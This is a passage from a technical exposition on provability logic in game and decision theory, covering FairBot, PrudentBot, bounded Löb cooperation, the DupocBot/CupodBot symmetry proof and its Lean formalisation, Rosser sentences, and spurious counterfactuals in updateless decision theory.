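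Barasz and colleagues call an agent modal if a formula of this logic gives its action against every opponent. The formula can refer to what the opponent does against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, but only inside boxes. FairBot's formula is □q, where q means that the opponent cooperates with FairBot.

When two modal agents meet, we can substitute one agent's formula into the other's. For two FairBots, this gives p ↔ □□p, where p means that the first cooperates with the second. In general, it gives an equation p ↔ φ(p) in which p occurs only inside boxes. By the fixed-point theorem of provability logic, every such equation has a solution that does not contain p, and all its solutions are provably equivalent. The solution of p ↔ □□p is a tautology, so the FairBots cooperate. The solution of Gödel's equation, p ↔ ¬□p, is ¬□⊥.

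Löb's theorem gives a short proof that the solution is unique:

1. Suppose that p and q both solve the equation, and let E be the sentence p ↔ q.
2. If E is provable, then p and q are interchangeable inside boxes, by L1 to L3. So PA proves □E → (φ(p) ↔ φ(q)).
3. Since p is equivalent to φ(p) and q to φ(q), PA proves □E → E.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

This proof does not depend on which number encodes which formula. Barasz and colleagues conclude that the formulas of two modal agents determine how the agents act against each other, however their source code is written. They also prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that the opponents act alike against everyone. CliqueBot is not modal, since it defects against a renamed copy of itself.

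Designers still have to check that their provability predicates satisfy the Löb conditions. As described earlier, changing the code of a single sentence can make a predicate violate L2 unless the designer also adjusts the predicate.

### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although FairBot would gain more by defecting. An agent that considers only how its opponent acts towards it cannot both defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot. If PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, so the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

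PrudentBot therefore also considers how its opponent treats DefectBot, which always defects. It cooperates if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the axiom ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when it fails to find a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so such a proof would make PA inconsistent. The claim that FairBot's search fails is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, which PA cannot prove.

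We can calculate the outcomes by assigning truth values in stages. ⊥ is false at every stage, and □A is true at a stage if A is true at all earlier stages. Every boxed sentence is therefore true at stage 0. The values eventually stop changing, and the final values give the actual outcome, given that PA proves only true sentences. In the table, p means that the first agent cooperates, C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

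| First agent and opponent | The first agent cooperates if | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, FairBot | □□p | C | C | C |
| FairBot, DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot, FairBot | □□p | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot, CooperateBot | □□⊥ | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot with PA in both tests, FairBot | □□p ∧ □¬□⊥ | C | D | D |

The last row shows that PrudentBot would lose FairBot's cooperation without the stronger theory. It would also defect against itself. Two members of the team wrote a program that checks outcomes of this kind. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe it in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* as fast enough for tournaments between dozens of agents.

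Whether PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot also depends on how the new axiom describes PA. If a designer used Feferman's description of PA's axioms, PA would already prove the resulting consistency sentence. PA+1 would then be no stronger than PA, and PrudentBot would defect against FairBot.

### Different definitions of the same agent

With unbounded proof searches, CIMCIC is equivalent to FairBot, although it seems to require less. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. If p states that CIMCIC cooperates and q states that its opponent does, this rule is p ↔ □(p → q). The solution is p ↔ □q, because GL proves that □(□q → q) is equivalent to □q. FairBot also cooperates exactly when □q holds.

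The post *Is there only one FairBot?* gives two more definitions equivalent to FairBot's, one from Vladimir Slepnev and one from James Payor. It asks whether FairBot is the only agent that cooperates with itself, cannot be exploited, and considers only how its opponent acts towards it. One commenter gives a counterexample with the formula □□q, an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This agent cooperates with itself and cannot be exploited, but PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot, defects against it because PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to show that the agent defects against DefectBot.

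PrudentBot would also cooperate with this agent if PrudentBot's second test used PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. Barasz and colleagues note that a stronger theory in the second test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without becoming less safe.

### Cooperation with a finite budget

DupocBot(k) is FairBot with a proof budget of k symbols. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, two copies cooperate with each other when k is large enough. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what two copies would do, and around 95% predicted that the proof searches would exhaust their budgets and both copies would defect.

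That prediction is correct when k is very small, because the budget must at least cover a sentence that names both programs. The budget at which cooperation begins therefore depends on the encoding.

The agents don't have to be copies or have equal budgets. Critch considers agents that search for longer proofs when their opponents have longer source code. Such an agent must cooperate if a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols shows that its opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code. If G grows fast enough, any two such agents cooperate once both values of k are above some threshold.

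How fast G has to grow depends on the cost of checking proofs. If this cost is linear in the length of the proof, G(ℓ) can be slightly above 6ℓ², which gives about 6 million extra symbols for an opponent with 1,000 symbols. If the cost is a polynomial of degree 16, like the upper bound that Duclaux and colleagues proved for their system, a suitable choice is slightly above 6ℓ¹⁷, or about 6 × 10⁵¹ symbols. Changing the encoding of proofs can therefore make the required search vastly longer even if the theorem still holds.

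Duclaux and colleagues define a bounded PrudentBot that runs both searches in the same system with the same budget. It defects against CooperateBot for large k. Whether it cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on whether proofs that a search failed fit within the budget, which is still unknown.

### Swapping the two actions

CupodBot(k) cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. For large k, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, because the bounded Löb theorem gives a proof of mutual defection. This happens even though CupodBot seems more generous than DupocBot, since it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

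Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet. They pointed out that the programs' mirror-image structure does not quite prove that the two take opposite actions, because swapping the actions in the programs does not swap them in the proof checker.

Duclaux and colleagues made the argument valid by choosing a suitable proof system. Their system, S, has two constants, c_C for "cooperate" and c_D for "defect", and adds one axiom about them to PA:

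(c_C = 0 ∧ c_D = 1) ∨ (c_C = 1 ∧ c_D = 0).

The axiom states that the actions are 0 and 1 but not which is which. S also includes the version of this axiom with the two constants swapped. The proof then runs as follows, for any k:

1. Take any proof in S and swap c_C and c_D throughout. The logical rules still apply, the axioms of PA contain neither constant, and the action axiom turns into its swapped version. The result is a proof with the same number of symbols.
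2. Swapping the actions everywhere in DupocBot(k), including in the sentence it tries to prove, produces CupodBot(k).
3. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Swapping the actions turns the first sentence into the second.
4. By step 1, either both searches succeed or both fail.
5. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect although S had proved that it cooperates. S proves only true sentences, so this is impossible.
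6. Both searches therefore fail, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Unlike the results from Löb's theorem, this one holds even for small budgets. The same symmetry shows that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other at exactly the budgets where two copies of DupocBot cooperate. The argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, because neither program refers to them.

The third step depends on how sentences name programs. If a sentence named DupocBot by the numeral for its code, swapping the constants would leave the numeral unchanged, and the new sentence would still be about DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each name by applying a function, reval(u, w, x), to the smaller of the two programs' codes. This function replaces every action 0 in program x with u and every action 1 with w.

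Suppose DupocBot has the code 500 and CupodBot has the code 700. Their names are then reval(c_C, c_D, 500) and reval(c_D, c_C, 500). If "cooperate" is 0 and "defect" is 1, the first name has the value 500 and the second has the value 700. Swapping the constants turns each name into the other. Sentences inside a provability claim need similar names.

S can still prove ordinary facts about programs when the order of the actions is left open. For example, it can prove "CooperateBot cooperates" because the sentence is true under either order. If "cooperate" is 1 instead, the name of CooperateBot stands for DefectBot, and the sentence means that DefectBot defects, which is also true.

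### If "cooperate" is always 0

Most programmers would set c_C = 0 and c_D = 1. The system would then have a one-line proof of c_C = 0 but no proof of the swapped sentence, c_D = 0, which is false. The first step of the argument would fail, so the argument would no longer guarantee that the two searches succeed or fail together.

Even a smaller change removes the exact symmetry. Without the swapped version of the action axiom, S would have to derive it, which takes extra symbols, so one of the two proofs might barely fit the budget while the other did not.

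DupocBot would still never cooperate with a defector, and CupodBot would never defect against a cooperator. With the actions fixed as 0 and 1, this leaves three possible outcomes:

- **DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.** Both searches fail, as in S.
- **Both cooperate.** DupocBot has proved within k symbols that CupodBot's search fails.
- **Both defect.** CupodBot has proved within k symbols that DupocBot's search fails.

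The last two outcomes require a proof that a search with budget k fails, and this proof must fit within the budget. As explained earlier, this would require a short proof of bounded consistency, and it is unknown whether one exists. If none exists, the conjecture is true for the fixed encoding too. Unequal budgets raise the same difficulty even in S, because swapping the actions does not swap the budgets.

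With unbounded searches, fixing the two actions makes no difference. If PA proved that CupodBot cooperates, it would also prove that a search for a PA proof fails, and therefore that PA is consistent. The same would follow if PA proved that FairBot, the unbounded DupocBot, defects. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so both searches fail. FairBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

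When proof searches are unbounded, CIMCIC is the same agent as FairBot, so its outcome against CupodBot is also settled. When they are bounded, CupodBot is the mirror image of DupocBot but not of CIMCIC, so the swapping argument doesn't apply and the outcome is still unknown.

### What the Lean proofs check

Duclaux and colleagues formalised S, the bounded Löb theorem, the swapping argument and the outcomes in Lean. Language models wrote most of the code over about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and statements. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step, accepted all the proofs, which have no gaps and use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The theorem about DupocBot and CupodBot covers every k.

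This work also corrected an error in an earlier hand analysis by Critch and colleagues, which stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection, and for large k it defects against every program. A proof of this implication would make DIMCID defect, and the implication would then be true because DIMCID does not cooperate. Since a proof of the implication would make it true, the bounded Löb theorem shows that such a proof exists for large k.

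Lean checks that the theorems follow from the definitions, but a person has to judge whether the definitions mean what they should. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that readers must trust, five of which concern the encoding of programs, sentences and proofs.

| Definition | What it specifies | What a mistake could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Program codes | The number that stands for each program | Two programs could share a code |
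| Names of programs | The term for a program within a sentence | A theorem could be about the wrong program |
| Names of formulas | The term for a sentence within a provability claim | The claim could be about the wrong sentence |
| Proof length | The number of symbols in a proof | The budget could favour one action |
| □ₖ | The formula for "has a proof with at most k symbols" | The formula could hold when there is no such proof |

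The other five specify the language and axioms, the form of sentences programs can search for, the particular sentence each search uses, how simulated programs refer to the players, and what each program does when it runs.

Program codes use a pairing function that packs two numbers into one, ⟨x, y⟩ = (x + y)² + y. For example, ⟨2, 3⟩ is 5² + 3 = 28. To decode 28, we take the largest square up to 28, which is 25. So x + y is 5, y is 28 − 25 = 3, and x is 5 − 3 = 2. A search program's code combines its budget, the code of the sentence it tries to prove, and the codes of the two programs it can run next.

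The length of a proof is the number of symbols in its steps, plus the number of steps, plus the length of any term it gives as an example for a "there is" claim. Every symbol counts as one, so swapping c_C and c_D never changes the length.

The formalisation builds on Saitou and Noguchi's *Foundation* (2023), a Lean library that covers first-order logic, arithmetic, incompleteness and provability logic. Readers therefore also have to trust the library's definitions of formulas, formula codes and proofs.

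Berns's *ModalAgents* (2026) formalises the agents of Barasz and colleagues in Lean. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it uses unbounded provability and defines neither proof lengths nor a procedure for evaluating programs. Readers therefore don't have to trust definitions of either, but they can't use it to determine whether a proof fits within DupocBot's length limit.

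## Does the order in which an agent searches for proofs change what it does?

The order can matter if an agent acts on the first suitable proof it finds. Such an agent may take $5 when it could have had $10, because it first finds a valid proof that taking $10 would give it nothing. FairBot avoids this problem because its action depends only on whether a proof of one particular sentence exists. Logicians began studying the order of proofs with a sentence that J. Barkley Rosser published in 1936.

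### Rosser's sentence

Gödel's version of the first incompleteness theorem assumes ω-consistency. Rosser found a sentence R that PA neither proves nor refutes as long as it is consistent. PA proves

R ↔ for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code.

1. Suppose PA proves R, and let p be the code of a proof. If PA is consistent, no number below p is the code of a proof of ¬R. PA can check this, so it proves that R is false, which is a contradiction.
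2. Suppose PA proves ¬R, and let q be the code of a proof. If PA is consistent, no number up to q is the code of a proof of R. PA can check this too, so it proves that any proof of R comes after a proof of ¬R. It therefore proves R, which is again a contradiction.

R is true, because there are no proofs of R for the statement to be wrong about.

The coding affects what R means, because one proof comes before another only if its code is smaller. Two numberings can order the same strings differently. Under the prime-power numbering described earlier, the string 0000 comes before ==, because their codes are 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 and 2⁵ × 3⁵ = 7,776. A numbering that lists strings by length puts == first. Blanck (2006), in *On Rosser sentences and proof predicates*, expects the order of proofs to change with the coding of sequences, the numbering of formulas or the proof system.

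R is also a Gödel sentence for Rosser provability, the order-sensitive notion in Heck's objection to Artemov. PA proves that ⊥ is not provable in this sense, so by the second incompleteness theorem this notion must violate one of the Löb conditions. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* states that no version of Rosser provability satisfies both L2 and L3. The proof that all Gödel sentences are equivalent uses both conditions, so it does not carry over to Rosser sentences.

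### Are all Rosser sentences equivalent?

David Guaspari and Robert Solovay showed in 1979 that whether PA proves all Rosser sentences equivalent depends on the provability predicate. *881*, a mailing-list post by Aguilera (2021), summarises the result. There are two predicates that are true of exactly the theorems of PA and satisfy the usual conditions, but PA proves that all Rosser sentences are equivalent only for the first.

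PA can formalize Rosser's argument, so it proves that if PA is consistent, every Rosser sentence is true. Two Rosser sentences can therefore differ in truth value only if PA is inconsistent, which PA cannot rule out. If PA were inconsistent, every sentence would have a proof, and a Rosser sentence would be true exactly when its first disproof came before its first proof. Whether PA can prove two Rosser sentences equivalent depends on what it can prove about the order of these proofs and disproofs.

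Blanck constructs both kinds of predicate explicitly. Each new predicate goes through PA's ordinary proofs in order and keeps a list of sentences that PA has proved to be Rosser sentences of the new predicate itself. If it ever reaches a proof or disproof of a sentence on the list, PA must be inconsistent, and the predicate then arranges the remaining proofs as follows:

- **All equivalent.** It puts the proof and disproof of every listed sentence in the same order, so all the sentences have the same truth value.
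- **Not all equivalent.** It puts the proof of the first sentence before its disproof, and the disproof of the second before its proof, so the two have opposite truth values.

If PA is consistent, this rearrangement happens only in models of PA that contain a nonstandard "proof of ⊥", so no one could detect it by inspecting actual proofs.

As far as Aguilera knew, the question was still open for ordinary predicates in 2021. Solovay (2003), in *Rosser sentences*, gives as examples the codings in Stephen Kleene's *Introduction to Metamathematics* and Joseph Shoenfield's *Mathematical Logic*. He did not know the answer for either coding, or whether the two answers had to agree. In another post, *Independence without forcing*, he says that the Rosser sentences constructed in 1979 are clearly not natural, but that it is unclear how to define "natural".

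One might hope to avoid the problem by choosing independent sentences in some other way. Kurahashi and Visser (2025), in *Extensional Independence*, prove that this cannot fully succeed. Suppose a formula ρ(x) gives, for every sentence A consistent with PA, a sentence ρ(⌜A⌝) that PA + A neither proves nor refutes. Suppose also that if PA proves A ↔ B, it proves ρ(⌜A⌝) ↔ ρ(⌜B⌝). These two requirements conflict:

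1. The diagonal lemma supplies sentences A and B such that PA proves A ↔ ρ(⌜A⌝) and B ↔ ¬ρ(⌜B⌝).
2. PA + A proves ρ(⌜A⌝), so by the first requirement PA + A must be inconsistent. PA therefore refutes A, and for the same reason it refutes B.
3. So PA proves A ↔ B, and by the second requirement it proves ρ(⌜A⌝) ↔ ρ(⌜B⌝).
4. But since PA refutes A and B, it refutes ρ(⌜A⌝) and proves ρ(⌜B⌝), which is a contradiction.

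The two requirements are compatible if the second applies only to sentences that are consistent with PA. Kurahashi and Visser construct a suitable Π₁ formula by using Guaspari and Solovay's method to choose the order of proofs. If the input is instead a program that lists a theory's axioms, even a weaker form of the second requirement is impossible to meet. Any computable choice of an independent sentence then depends on which program lists the axioms.

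### The $5 and $10 problem

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to choose the policy with the best expected result, assuming its algorithm always follows that policy. Vladimir Slepnev's version replaces expectations with proofs. The agent knows its own source code and that of its environment. For each action, it searches for a proof in PA of a sentence of the form "if I take this action, I get this much", and it takes the action with the highest proven amount.

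*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) uses an environment with two actions. Taking $5 yields $5, and taking $10 yields $10. PA can prove both facts from the environment's code. But a conditional with a false first part is true, so if PA proves that the agent won't take $10, it also proves "if I take $10, I get $0."

To separate the order of the search from the order of proofs, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle that answers whether PA proves a given sentence. The agent tests possible amounts for each action in a fixed order and records the first one for which the answer is yes. Suppose it tests $5 first for the action of taking $5, and $0 first for the action of taking $10. Let F be the sentence "the agent takes $5". PA can then carry out this argument:

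1. PA proves that taking $5 yields $5. The agent tests this amount first, so it records $5.
2. Suppose □F. Since the agent takes only one action, PA also proves that it does not take $10.
3. PA then proves "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0". The agent tests $0 first for this action, so it records $0.
4. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes $5, which makes F true.
5. Steps 2 to 4 show that PA proves □F → F. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F.

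PA proves only true sentences, so the agent does take $5. The conditional "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0" is then vacuously true. Benson-Tilsen calls such conditionals spurious counterfactuals. The agent never tests the more useful conditional, "if the agent takes $10, it gets $10."

The first and third steps require PA to prove what the search order is. If an agent listed all proofs by code and stopped at the first one for each action, the argument would depend on the encoding, because PA would have to prove that the misleading proof has a smaller code than the accurate one. Rosser's sentence uses the same kind of comparison.

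### How a misleading proof can come first

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows that checking every proof for validity does not protect an agent from spurious proofs. In the example, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A separate program, Q, sends the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action.

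Let X be the sentence "action 1 yields 5, and any other choice by the agent yields at most 5". Q searches for a proof of X and sends it to the agent if it finds one. X and Q refer to each other, which the recursion theorem allows. If X is provable, the agent receives the proof and takes action 1, so X is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem X is provable, and the agent gets 5.

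The same thing can happen without a malicious designer. Suppose the environment runs a long calculation before it returns 10. The accurate proof that the other action is better has to cover the calculation, which makes it longer. The misleading proof doesn't need to cover that code, so it stays about the same length. A proof searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may find the misleading proof first. If the long calculation returned 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice because of a misleading proof.

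To identify misleading conditionals, a commenter on Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) suggests rejecting "if P, then Q" when PA has a shorter proof of ¬P or of Q. A reply points out that someone could defeat this test by modifying the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Under this proposal, the agent's behavior would depend on proof length instead of search order, and proof length varies with the encoding and the proof calculus.

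### Taking any action that PA rules out

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". Before considering any amounts, the agent checks whether PA proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, the agent takes that action immediately.

The agent never has to do this, because PA would then have proved something false. So PA does not prove that the agent avoids $10. PA therefore proves only one amount for that action, since proofs of "if I take $10, I get $0" and "if I take $10, I get $10" would show that the agent does not take $10. The Löbian argument also fails, because a proof that the agent takes $5 would now make it take $10.

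If PA proves only true sentences and the agent has an oracle, the rule makes all the proofs about an action agree on the amount, so it doesn't matter which one the agent finds first. The order in which the agent applies the rule to different actions doesn't affect its choice either, because PA never rules out any of them. Slepnev uses the rule to show that the agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The rule doesn't help when PA proves no amount for some action, which Slepnev says often happens in games between different agents.

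Without an oracle, an agent can use two proof budgets, considering proofs of up to n symbols about amounts and proofs of up to m symbols that it will avoid an action. If a misleading proof and an accurate one both fit within n symbols, they combine into a proof of about 2n symbols that the agent avoids the action. If m is large enough to include this proof, the agent takes the action, and PA has proved a falsehood. So when m is that large, no misleading proof fits within n symbols if an accurate one does. The search order then no longer matters, but the designer has to choose budgets that suit the encoding.

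Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. An agent that uses probabilities could take any action it assigns probability 0, but in at least one framework this might raise that probability only to an infinitesimal.

### Choosing the search order

A designer can also keep the simple agent and choose the order in which it tests amounts. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent records either the first amount tested for an action or the true amount, so the order of the other amounts does not matter. The order in which proofs of a conditional appear does not matter either, because the oracle reports only whether a proof exists.

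Benson-Tilsen's general theorem gives a rule for the two-action example. If the agent takes $10 when the recorded amounts are equal, then it takes $5 exactly when the first amount it tests for taking $10 is below both $5 and the first amount it tests for taking $5.

| First test for taking $5 | First test for taking $10 | Recorded for taking $5 | Recorded for taking $10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
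| $5 | $0 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $10 | $3 | $5 | $3 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $100 | $100 | $5 | $10 | $10 |

In the third row, the agent makes the right choice partly because of a misleading proof that taking $5 yields nothing. The last row is the only one without misleading proofs. Neither action can yield $100, so PA could prove "if I take this action, I get $100" only by proving that the agent doesn't take the action. The agent would then record $100 for that action and favor it. Testing an impossibly high amount first thus has the same effect as Nesov's rule.

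Benson-Tilsen proves that, for this class of agents, no other kind of search order guarantees the best result in every environment. The first amount tested for each action must be at least as high as any possible payoff. Otherwise, if another action yields more than the lowest of these first amounts, a Löbian argument can make the agent reject the action with that lowest amount, however high its payoff. With this repair, the agent's choice still depends on order, but the order now comes from a list of amounts in the agent's program, which the designer can control, rather than from the codes of proofs.

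### Modal updateless decision theory

In modal versions of updateless decision theory, the agent and its environment are formulas of provability logic. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the actions in a fixed order. It takes the first action for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If it finds no such proof, it takes a default action.

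Suppose the agent considers taking $5 before taking $10. It first tests "if I take $5, I get $10". Since only the other action yields $10, this amounts to ¬F. The agent therefore takes $5 if PA proves ¬F. Otherwise it tests "if I take $10, I get $10", which PA proves, and takes $10. This gives

F ↔ □¬F.

So ¬F, the sentence that the agent takes $10, is equivalent to the claim that PA does not prove ¬F. This makes ¬F a Gödel sentence, and PA proves it equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Since PA is consistent, the agent takes $10, but PA cannot prove that it does. Testing the best outcome first has the same effect as a separate rule against misleading proofs, which this agent does not have.

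As with the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, the result does not depend on the codes of proofs, as long as the provability predicate satisfies the Löb conditions. The order in which the agent considers its actions still affects what PA can prove about it. If the agent considers taking $10 first, it immediately finds the proof it needs, and PA can prove that it takes $10. The agent also takes $10 in the other order, but then another agent that waits for a PA proof of this choice never finds one.

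An agent can also choose badly when the search order plays no part. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an environment in which action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 yields 5. The agent, a simplified form of modal updateless decision theory, takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10. Otherwise it takes action 2. PA can reason as follows:

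1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent".
2. The agent has found a proof, and PA can verify this. So PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent, so action 1 yields 0.

PA thus proves that taking action 1 yields 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although PA is consistent and action 1 seems to offer 10. This conditional is misleading in a different way from the earlier ones, because PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1. If it did, it would prove that some sentence is unprovable, and so prove its own consistency. PA proves no other amount for action 1, so changing the search order would not help. But if the environment described PA's axioms differently, using Feferman's version of the consistency sentence, PA would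 prove that action 1 yields 10, and the agent would take it.
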